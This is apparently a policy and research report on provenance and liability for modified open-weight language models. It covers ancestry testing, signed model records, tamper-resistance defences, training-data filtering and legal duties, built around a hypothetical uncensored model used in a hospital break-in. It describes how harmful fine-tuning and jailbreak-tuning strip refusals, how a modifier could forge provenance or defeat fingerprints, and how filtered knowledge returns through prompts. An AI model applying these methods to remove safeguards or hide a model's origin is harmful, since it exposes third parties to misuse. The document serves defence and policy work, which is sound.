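A bill of materials helps an honest integrator most. From the record above, the startup would learn that the developer's licence forbids illegal use and that the model refuses almost nothing. If researchers later found a hidden weakness in the original, the startup could see that its model might have inherited it. After the break-in, investigators could use the hash to identify the exact file the agent was running, even if the hobbyist had since deleted the page.

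These benefits depend on the startup checking what it downloads. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), some producers sign their models, but the systems that download and run those models still rely on people to check the signatures. A busy engineer can easily skip that step.

The Hugging Face figures suggest that careless modifiers will mostly leave the record blank unless they are required to fill it in, and neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act is likely to require anything from a hobbyist. Automating the record could help more than urging people to complete it. In the OWASP records, the fields that a tool could fill, such as name and version, were complete, while those that relied on the uploader's effort often were not. Fine-tuning software loads the base model, so it could record the model's name and hash automatically. Erfan and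 colleagues describe research tools that generate a signed record during training. Others, such as AICert, use secure hardware to produce proof of the training settings and data, which is much stronger evidence than a modifier's word.

None of this constrains a malicious modifier, who can decline to use such tools. Someone who plants a weakness in a model can also name a respected parent, copy the parent's hash, invent good test results and sign everything with a new key, and every signature check would succeed. Examining the model itself might still expose the false parent. Signing does prevent a modifier from passing off an altered copy as the developer's own release to anyone who checks the developer's signature. A false record could also become evidence of deceit if investigators can connect the key to a person.

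The hobbyist in the example doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. People who publish uncensored models usually advertise what they have done, so the hobbyist might fill in every field truthfully. That would help the startup but not prevent the attack. A signed test result showing 10 refusals in 500 requests makes the model more attractive to a customer who wants one that never refuses.

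### Could hubs and buyers refuse undocumented models?

If the problem is that modifiers leave records blank, hubs could reject uploads that lack a signature or a completed record, and companies could refuse to buy products built on models that lack them. Nvidia's catalogue shows that a hub can sign all of its own releases.

Hugging Face is a very different kind of hub, though. Almost anyone can upload a model, and Erfan and colleagues counted 1.1 million created there in 2025, more than 3,000 a day. A rule that every model needs a signature would be easy to enforce automatically, but a pseudonymous uploader could comply in minutes. Requiring a verified identity would better show who uploaded a model, but it would drive away some harmless contributors who prefer to stay anonymous.

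A rule that every field must be filled in would be even weaker. Nearly all the records in the OWASP study had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Under such a rule, uploaders would probably enter more placeholder text unless someone checked what they wrote.

Buyers have more power over companies than hubs have over hobbyists, because a company that loses a sale has a reason to improve its records. CISA advises organisations to request SBOMs and suggests they may treat one as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential information. The customer who attacked the hospital would never have asked for an SBOM, but the startup sells the same agent to everybody. If enough other customers had insisted on a documented model with working safeguards, the attacker would have received that version too. The attacker could still have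 downloaded an uncensored model and built an agent around it, though that takes more skill than buying a subscription.

A hub could also concentrate on the models that people use. Only about 3% of the models on Hugging Face had more than 100 downloads when Erfan and colleagues collected their data. The hub could let anyone upload a modified model, but once downloads pass a set number, require the uploader to provide the parent model's name and hash and the results of a safety test run before and after the change. It could then rerun the test on a sample of those models. An uploader could avoid the rule by posting the same files under a new name, but each new page would start with no downloads and no reputation.

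## Can a model's ancestry be tested from the model itself?

Someone who modifies a model can try to hide its origin by leaving the record blank, or by naming a false parent and signing the result. The weights are harder to disguise because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. An altered copy therefore usually resembles the original in its weights, and often in its answers. Researchers have developed tests that measure this resemblance and estimate how likely it is to be a coincidence.

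If an investigator has both sets of weights and nobody has tried to disguise the copy, the best tests are rarely wrong. They are less reliable when the investigator can only send the model prompts. In the hospital example, a test could show that the startup's agent runs on a descendant of the developer's model, even if the hobbyist claimed to have trained that descendant from scratch.

| Approach | What the investigator needs | What the developer must do before release |
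|---|---|---|
| Compare weights | The files of both models | Nothing |
| Compare outputs | The ability to send prompts to both models and to some unrelated ones | Nothing |
| Look for a planted mark | The developer's secret prompts or key, and the suspect model's answers | Plant the mark |

If the startup offered its agent only through a web browser, an investigator would have to rely on the agent's outputs or a planted mark, unless a court ordered the startup to hand over the weights.

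### Comparing outputs

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only a model's outputs. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of control models, which do similar work but cannot be the suspect's parent. It records the first token each model produces for each prompt. It avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost any two models would complete those the same way.

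Suppose the suspect gives the same token as the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest control model on 540. Across both comparisons, the match rate is 58%. A standard test for comparing two proportions divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(0.58 × 0.42 × 2/1,000) ≈ 3.6

If the suspect matched both models equally often, a gap this large in the parent's favour would occur only about 0.015% of the time, a p-value of 0.00015. Comparing the parent with 20 control models gives 20 chances for a fluke. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by 20, which gives 0.003, still far below the usual limit of 0.05. The other 19 control models matched the suspect less often, so those comparisons pass more easily.

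The suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with any of the control models, and a lucky choice of prompts explains this poorly. The result does not mean there is a 99.7% chance that the suspect was derived from the possible parent. The two models might have been trained on similar data, both might descend from a third model, or the possible parent might have been derived from the suspect. The choice of control models also matters, because two unrelated medical models will look closely related if all the controls are general chatbots.

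Using more prompts does not solve this problem. With 10,000 prompts, a gap of only 2.5 percentage points would give the same z, and small gaps like that often have innocent causes. Nikolić and colleagues saw this in tests of over 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. As they added prompts, the test found more of the real parent-child pairs but also made more false matches. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80% to 90% of the real pairs, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. Almost all its matches were correct when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, but fewer than 10% were correct when they used only four randomly chosen controls for a varied group of models.

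*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on other models. The test identified 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. That is good enough for checking a specific suspicion, but at the same false-positive rate, a search through a million unrelated models on Hugging Face would wrongly flag about 400.

Another output test avoids the problem of similar training data. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to training examples that came later in the developer's training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show no such pattern, even if it was trained on exactly the same text. In tests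 on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was about one in 100 million or smaller in all but six cases.

The test requires the training data in its original order. Most developers keep this data private, so usually only a model's own developer could run the test. A developer willing to repeat the last part of its model's training on reshuffled data could even test a few hundred tokens of text, such as posts from a suspicious social media account, without access to the model that generated them.

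### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, which could be reordered without changing the model's answers. Random numbers chosen before training determine their order, and ordinary training preserves it. If two companies train models separately, there is no particular reason to expect the 17th unit in one to resemble the 17th in the other.

The main test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. If the models are unrelated, the order of the pairs is random, so the test gives an exact p-value without any knowledge of the training data.

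Researchers used model weights to test for shared ancestry among 21 models with the same architecture. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210, with p-values too small for the software to represent. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, the test correctly found no link. Outputs were a less reliable guide to ancestry than weights. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

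A modifier who knows about this test can defeat it by rearranging the units. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that first matches the units of one model to those of the other. This version still separated related from unrelated models after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch, though its p-values no longer have a mathematical guarantee. Neither version can distinguish a parent and child from two siblings.

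Li and colleagues found a way to tell which of two related models came first by comparing them with a third model from the same family. Different fine-tuning runs push the weights in largely unrelated directions, so the weight changes that lead from a parent to two of its children have almost no overlap. The changes that lead from one child to the parent and to the other child do overlap, because both include reversing the first child's own training. If both children had moved equally far from the parent in unrelated directions, the overlap would be 0 when measured from the parent and about 0.71 when measured from a child, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In real models, it averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from a child.

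This method picked the right parent 95% of the time across 16 families of language models, and 99% of the time when it used every available relative. The tests counted the parent declared by the uploader as the right answer, and did not include deliberately disguised models.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that lets anyone run a simpler weight comparison. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. In its main test, it identified the right parent for all 13 models. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models, although with so few comparisons the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The tool also works on quantised files. A four-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of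 the same shape.

### Marks planted before release

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts. A suspect model that gives the same answers probably descends from the marked model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most unmarked models had less than a 10% chance of giving the secret answer to a typical prompt. If the prompts were independent, the chance of one of these models matching all of ten secret answers would be below one in ten billion. In practice an investigator has to accept fewer matches, because fine-tuning can erase some of the trained answers.

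Another approach leaves a statistical pattern in everything the model writes. *Watermark Basins* (2026) checks for false alarms by ranking the developer's secret key against a bank of 1,000 keys. On models without the pattern, false alarms occurred about as often as expected at the chosen threshold.

Planted marks cannot help trace models already released without them. They also have to be in the weights, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn off a watermark that separate software adds to the text. A developer that reveals its secret prompts to prove a model's ancestry also shows every other modifier which answers to train away.

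### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely hides a model's ancestry from someone who has the weights. Zhu and colleagues could still link a mathematics model called Llemma to Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, compared with the one million tokens used by the hobbyist in the hospital example. Some other methods are less robust. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that several existing fingerprinting methods mostly measure whether two models learned from similar text, so they can miss a descendant retrained on very different material.

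*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the internal patterns behind their refusals. These patterns survived quantisation, fine-tuning and merging, but they were vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. The method is therefore a poor choice for tracing uncensored models, whose refusals have been removed.

Changing a model's structure interferes with ancestry tests more than retraining it does. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a method that compares weights directly found almost no similarity between a model and its pruned version, which had parts removed to make it smaller. The second test from Zhu and colleagues handles some of these cases, and identified which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one.

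Merged models have several parents, and most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. An investigator who has the right list of candidates can therefore estimate each parent's share. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, Bin Adil and Aamir estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. Their tool still did not label the model a merge, because two of the parents were nearly identical and the merging method had added noise. If the true parents are missing from the list, the tool may divide their shares among more distant ancestors.

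Comparing weights does not reveal a distilled model's teacher, the model whose answers it was trained on. When Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on Claude's chemistry answers, a weight test would have identified Llama as the parent and missed Claude's contribution. A watermark in the teacher's text can sometimes reveal the teacher. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained new models on text from watermarked ones, then detected the watermark in about 80% of the new models' texts, compared with about 1% of texts from models without a watermarked teacher. Without a watermark, the question of which model was the teacher may have no clear answer. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs.

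All these results are weaker against a modifier who tries to hide a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that have defeated fingerprints previously thought robust. A hobbyist who openly advertises an uncensored copy would have little reason to hide its origin, unlike a company that had dropped a restrictive licence and claimed the model as its own.

### Two public disputes

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group had measured how widely certain weights vary within each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Bin Adil and Aamir report that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Zhang (2025) reports that the group also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

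Huawei's research lab denied the accusation, saying it had developed the model itself and had not started from another company's, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The copyright notice is weak evidence, because a company can reuse open-source code without copying any weights. The correlation is stronger evidence, but it reduces billions of weights to one number per layer, and similar designs or training methods might produce similar curves. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the analysis, and they built their tool partly in response.

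A South Korean dispute had a clearer outcome. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the startup Upstage, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government programme to build national AI models, so undeclared derivation from a foreign model would have been serious. Ko's main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between the models' LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that adjust the scale of signals inside a model.

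Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called this a statistical illusion, according to Digital Today. The next day he presented training logs and checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) to about 70 people from industry and government, while about 2,000 more watched online. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry would carry out another round of verification. The dispute was over within days, and The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* quotes officials praising both sides for resolving it.

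Kim's statistical objection was a good one. LayerNorm weights typically start at 1 and often stay positive. Cosine similarity, the measure Ko used, is high for any two lists of numbers clustered around the same positive value. Two unrelated lists that average 1, with a typical spread of 0.18, would score about 97%. Ko's figure therefore meant little without the scores of unrelated models for comparison.

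Upstage could defend itself because it had kept training records and was willing to show them. A smaller developer might not have such records, or officials to show them to. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents another output test, warns that a false match can cause reputational and legal harm. It argues that similar answers alone cannot support a claim of copied weights or shared ancestry, and that the accused needs a way to contest the result.

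### Who made the change?

After the hospital break-in, a weight test could link the startup's agent to the developer's model. If the startup had fine-tuned its copy further, investigators might also show that it came from the hobbyist's version and not directly from the original. Li and colleagues created five chains of successively fine-tuned models as a test and put the models in the right order in all five.

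None of this would give investigators the hobbyist's name. Weights don't record which account uploaded them, and someone else may have reposted the hobbyist's file under a new name. Two people who run the same tool on the same original could also produce almost identical copies, and then the weights could not show whose copy the startup had used. To identify the hobbyist, investigators would need the startup's download history and the hub's account records, and even those might lead only to a disposable email address.

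A successful ancestry test therefore most clearly identifies the original developer, who was probably already known. It proves that the model was built from the developer's weights, but under liability law the developer can still argue that the defect arose after release.

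## Can safeguards be built to survive modification?

The developer's responsibility for the hospital break-in depends partly on whether it could have built safeguards that the hobbyist could not remove. No published method reliably protects a model's refusals from a determined modifier. Developers can do more by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because removing the refusals then exposes less of it. Even so, researchers estimate that someone with suitable data could add the missing knowledge to the models studied so far for less than $100 of computing.

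### What tamper resistance means

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make the work onerous. A useful claim of tamper resistance therefore has to state how much work the safeguard withstands. It can take this form:

harm(A(M)) ≤ h for every change A within the budget, and ability(M) ≥ u

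Here M is the released model and A(M) is an altered copy. The limit h is the highest acceptable score on a test of harmful performance, and u is the lowest acceptable score on a test of general ability. The budget caps the data, training steps and computing power used to alter the model. A developer might claim that nobody can raise its model's score on a test of dangerous biology above 30% with 10,000 training steps, 300 million tokens and $1,000 of computing, and that the unaltered model scores at least 60% on a general test.

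Without the condition on general ability, a model that knows nothing would count as a solution, because it cannot help an attacker. Testers often set a similar condition for the altered copy, as Hossain and colleagues did in TamperBench.

Nobody can try every possible change, so a test can disprove a claim of tamper resistance but never prove it. Results also depend heavily on who runs the test. Casper and colleagues note that people who invent defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack defences added after a model's main training, the best ones last only several hundred steps.

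### Training against simulated attacks

One approach is to attack the model during its own safety training. The best-known example is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. It solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

Inner: θ′ = the weights after K steps of harmful fine-tuning, starting from θ

Outer: choose θ to minimise harm(θ′) + λ × damage(θ)

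The symbol θ stands for the weights that the developer plans to release. In the inner loop, the developer copies them and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, the developer measures how harmful the attacked copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective next time. The second term penalises any loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The developer then discards the attacked copy and repeats the process many times with new copies.

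This prepares the model only for attacks like the simulated ones. Longer simulations would help, but they take a lot of compute because TAR runs a new attack for every outer step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which needs less compute. It runs one long attack, records how far the attack moved each weight, and reuses that record for many rounds of defence.

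How well PATCHER works depends on the attacker's data. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on harmful examples and counted how often it complied with a standard list of harmful requests. Compared with ordinary safety training, PATCHER reduced compliance from 56% to 18% with one set of examples, but only from 76% to 71% with another. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both tests, with compliance rates of 91% and 97%.

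### Making harmful fine-tuning slow or destructive

Other defences try to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective or self-defeating. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), which surveys fifteen methods, calls these strategies anchoring and self-destruction, respectively.

Anchoring methods, such as TAR and RepNoise, aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful material toward random noise, so that the model retains less information that fine-tuning could use.

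Self-destruction methods let an attacker remove a model's safeguards but are meant to ruin the model in the process. SDD trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Undoing this training to get real answers is supposed to damage the model's ability to follow any instructions. SEAM adjusts the weights so that a training step toward harmful answers also makes the model worse at answering ordinary questions. If these methods worked reliably, the hobbyist could still remove the refusals but would end up with a model that nobody wanted to use.

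Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the set, at each of three training speeds. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

At the highest training speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527. The undefended version reached 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference.

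In one combination of defence and model, the safeguard held. The defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but the defended Zephyr answered only 43% of general questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66% for the ordinary version. CTRAP, a self-destruction method, partly worked. Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while its general score fell from 57% to 50%, so the attacker lost some of the model's general ability but still had a usable model.

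### How TamperBench ranks attacks and defences

Each study of a defence tends to use its own attacks and scoring, which makes the results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put them on the same footing. Its nine types of tampering fall into four groups:

| Group | Types | What the modifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | 2 | Trains on ordinary data, with or without an adapter |
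| Direct harmful fine-tuning | 3 | Trains on harmful answers, with or without an adapter, or in several languages |
| Jailbreak-tuning | 3 | Trains on harmful answers combined with a jailbreak technique |
| Changes to internal signals | 1 | Alters the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights alone |

Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging. One version produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, with an average of 0.84. Direct harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.81 to 0.82 for the two single-language types, so an attacker loses little by choosing a simpler method.

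Of the five Llama versions that already had defences, the one using TAR resisted malicious changes best. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. CRL, another of the defences, kept the general score at 45% and reduced the harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it did almost nothing against malicious fine-tuning. The other three defences generally failed.

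The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. TAR again performed best, but on only one model, where it lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious changes from 0.85 to 0.79. Four defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models with safety training. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did the most damage to the Llama models, cutting their general scores from around 40% to below 10% while leaving harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

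TAR ranked first here but last in the PATCHER study, which suggests that a defence's rank depends on the model and the attack. Neither study found that TAR kept harmfulness low. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) also found that recent defences against harmful fine-tuning fail against simple attacks.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

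All these defences are meant to control what a model does with knowledge it already has. A developer can instead remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data. TamperBench's published tests did not cover this approach because they concerned refusals.

The main study is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025), by researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about subjects related to biological weapons.

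Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A small language model, trained on expert-labelled examples, then classified the rest by whether they were really about a dangerous subject. This second stage matters because a school biology page can also mention pathogens.

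The researchers compared a strict version of the filter with a looser one. The strict version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8% to 9% of the total. The looser version used the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens of training, so it removed only about 5% of the documents in that part.

The full filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The share should be even smaller for a larger model, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while that needed for training also grows with the number of weights. For a 70-billion-weight model trained on the same text, the share would be around 0.1%.

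Filtering worked well on the unaltered models. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that gave no answer options to compare, and they showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the papers behind the blocklist. They withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated the other defences in the study. This helps accountability because a hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

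The main weakness of filtering is that someone can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models could then answer well. An agent with a search tool could find such papers itself.

A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked these answers but failed once the researchers also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search their own field better than novices and the same may be true of models, though nobody had tested this on large models.

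Filtering affects what a model knows but not how willing it is to help. O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. A modifier could still remove a filtered model's refusals, and the model would then try to answer questions about weapons but often get them wrong.

Later work has made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to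 that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are far larger than any in these studies.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and also used some of them to train the model against medical knowledge. At regular intervals during the main training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting those documents. With this added step, a model with a billion weights needed 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. The method harmed the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, about a seventh as much as its knowledge of medicine.

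### Why the budget matters

Even a safeguard improved twentyfold can take little compute to defeat. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the amount of fine-tuning needed to defeat the safeguard rose from about 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning on 2.1 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single high-end chip can do in under a minute.

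| Study | What the developer left out | Fine-tuning used to restore it | Estimated computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Text related to biological weapons | Up to about 300 million tokens | Under $100 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion weights | Virus proteins, from a model of proteins | Up to about 1.4 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion weights | Medical text, with added suppression | 2.1 million tokens | Well under $1 |

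These rows can't be ranked against each other, because the models differ and each study measured recovery differently. The first two cost estimates come from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, the work they criticize here.

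The costs leave out the work of finding suitable data. This made little difference to Maiwald and colleagues because protein sequences are mostly public, but text about weapons could be much harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contained only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. They think data could be a bigger obstacle than computing, but they did not measure how good an attacker's data would have to be. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on who can obtain the most dangerous data.

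The budget also explains why the inventors of a defence and its critics can both report accurate results. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Harmfulness on one Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of the defence they tried. A developer could accurately publish the first result alone and leave out that the safeguard offers almost no protection against a full-strength attack.

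An attacker can decide how long to run an attack after seeing the released model, and extra steps take little compute. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from an older field of computer security research that testers should double the length of an attack and check whether it becomes more successful, because almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. They recommend measuring harm and general ability repeatedly as an attack continues, and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. They do not claim that the one defence that withstood their longest attack would have held indefinitely.

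### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Filtering works best when a dangerous subject is narrow and most users can do without it. A model can help with school biology, medical records or computer code without knowing how to make a virus spread more easily. Some researchers need that knowledge, but a developer could serve them separately. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small group of weights. The developer can delete those weights from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

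Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to find it, understand how an attacker could exploit it and check that the repair works. An attacker needs nearly the same skills. A filter that removed everything about software flaws would produce a coding model that writes insecure programs and cannot repair them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and none of the filtering studies described here tested it.

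Hacking also depends less on facts that appear in only a few documents. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, most of its hacking failures came from general problems such as poor time management. A model that gets better at planning and programming will therefore tend to get better at hacking, whatever text its developer filtered out of the training data. GLM-5.3 gained much of its skill through practice in simulated environments. Leaving that practice out would have been simpler than searching trillions of tokens for dangerous text, but it would also have made the model less useful to defenders.

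Even in biology, the success of filtering depends on how it is done. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, and that developers rarely publish enough about their filters for others to work out why. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

### Could the law require such safeguards?

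The evidence does not support a law requiring refusals to survive modification. No defence in TamperBench met that standard, so a strict rule would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of capable models. Some people may want such a ban, but a legislature should debate it openly rather than introduce it as a technical requirement. A vague rule requiring only "tamper-resistant" safeguards would be too easy to meet, because a developer could test them against a weak attack and publish the result.

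A duty to filter a few narrow subjects out of training data, starting with biological weapons, is more realistic. Filtering costs little compared with training, doesn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities, and has effects that survive ordinary fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates data curation and an audit with full access to the model as the two most important measures available. These ratings are the researchers' best guesses, and the institute helped develop the filtering method it recommends.

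The duty to filter training data would have to fall on whoever does the main training, since a hobbyist or startup that receives a finished model cannot filter what the model has already learned. It could apply only to new models. Even without a statute, the low cost of filtering would help a claimant argue under American negligence law that a careful developer would have filtered its data.

The case against such a duty is that the evidence comes from small models. *Deep Ignorance* tested models that were weaker than others of their size, using multiple-choice and similar questions on harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Nobody has shown that filtering would stop a capable model from helping someone build a weapon. A well-funded attacker could also restore the knowledge or use an older, unfiltered model. The law could therefore reasonably require developers to filter and to report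 how well it worked, but it should not make them guarantee the result.

The law would still need a standard for judging the work. One version, based on the studies above, could look like this:

| Element | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Subject | A published list of narrow topics, such as methods for making pathogens more dangerous |
| Budget | At least 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, with the computing cost stated |
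| Limit on harm | The altered model scores no higher than a named older model that is already public |
| General ability | The released model stays within a stated margin of a comparable unfiltered one |
| Method | Results at several points during the attack, with the same attack on an unfiltered model |
| Missing knowledge | A separate score for when the tester supplies relevant documents in the prompt |
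| Tester | Someone independent, with full access to the weights and a free choice of attack |

The budget matches the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is a starting point, not a safe level. Regulators would have to raise it as computing gets cheaper and better data becomes available. A developer that missed the limit could still have met its duty by filtering competently and disclosing the result, though that result might be a reason not to publish the weights.

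Comparing an altered model with its unfiltered counterpart could be expensive because it would require a second frontier model, which a developer would not train just for a test. The developer could instead compare smaller models trained on the same data, as researchers do now. This evidence would be weaker, but existing results suggest that filtering has more effect on larger models.

No standard procedure exists yet for worst-case tests, in which a developer deliberately fine-tunes its own model to be harmful before release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running one. The UK AI Security Institute calls such testing a crucial step. A developer can run the test even when no safeguard works, so a law could require testing for hacking ability without requiring a filter.

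In the hospital case, a duty to filter out biological weapons knowledge would not have prevented the break-in. A mandatory worst-case test might have shown the developer how well its model could attack a network with its refusals removed, while the developer could still keep the weights private.

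## How should responsibility be divided?

A mandatory test before release would put responsibility on the developer. Other proposals would divide duties among everyone in the supply chain, regulate the people who modify models, or leave publishers free to release models and rely on punishing and defending against misuse.

Economists have a simple rule for choosing between parties: hold responsible whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. In the hospital break-in, that is probably the startup, if we set aside the people who could never pay. The case for acting before the developer publishes the weights is stronger for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

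### Duties for whoever has control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argued in *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026) that developers should be allowed to publish weights by default but be responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Model hubs would be responsible for showing where files came from and whether they are intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

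Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He now thinks drugs are the wrong comparison, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. He prefers the comparison with cars, where manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards and drivers have to pass a test.

Buytaert's approach is attractive mainly because it gives each duty to someone able to carry it out. The Drupal project cannot control what people publish with its software, so he does not hold it responsible for a fraudulent website. But the project decides when to disclose a security flaw, and it can give site owners a fair chance to install the fix. Riegler and colleagues, who also want to assign duties according to control, note that the usual legal roles (provider, deployer, distributor and importer) do not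 clearly cover whoever builds the harness around a model.

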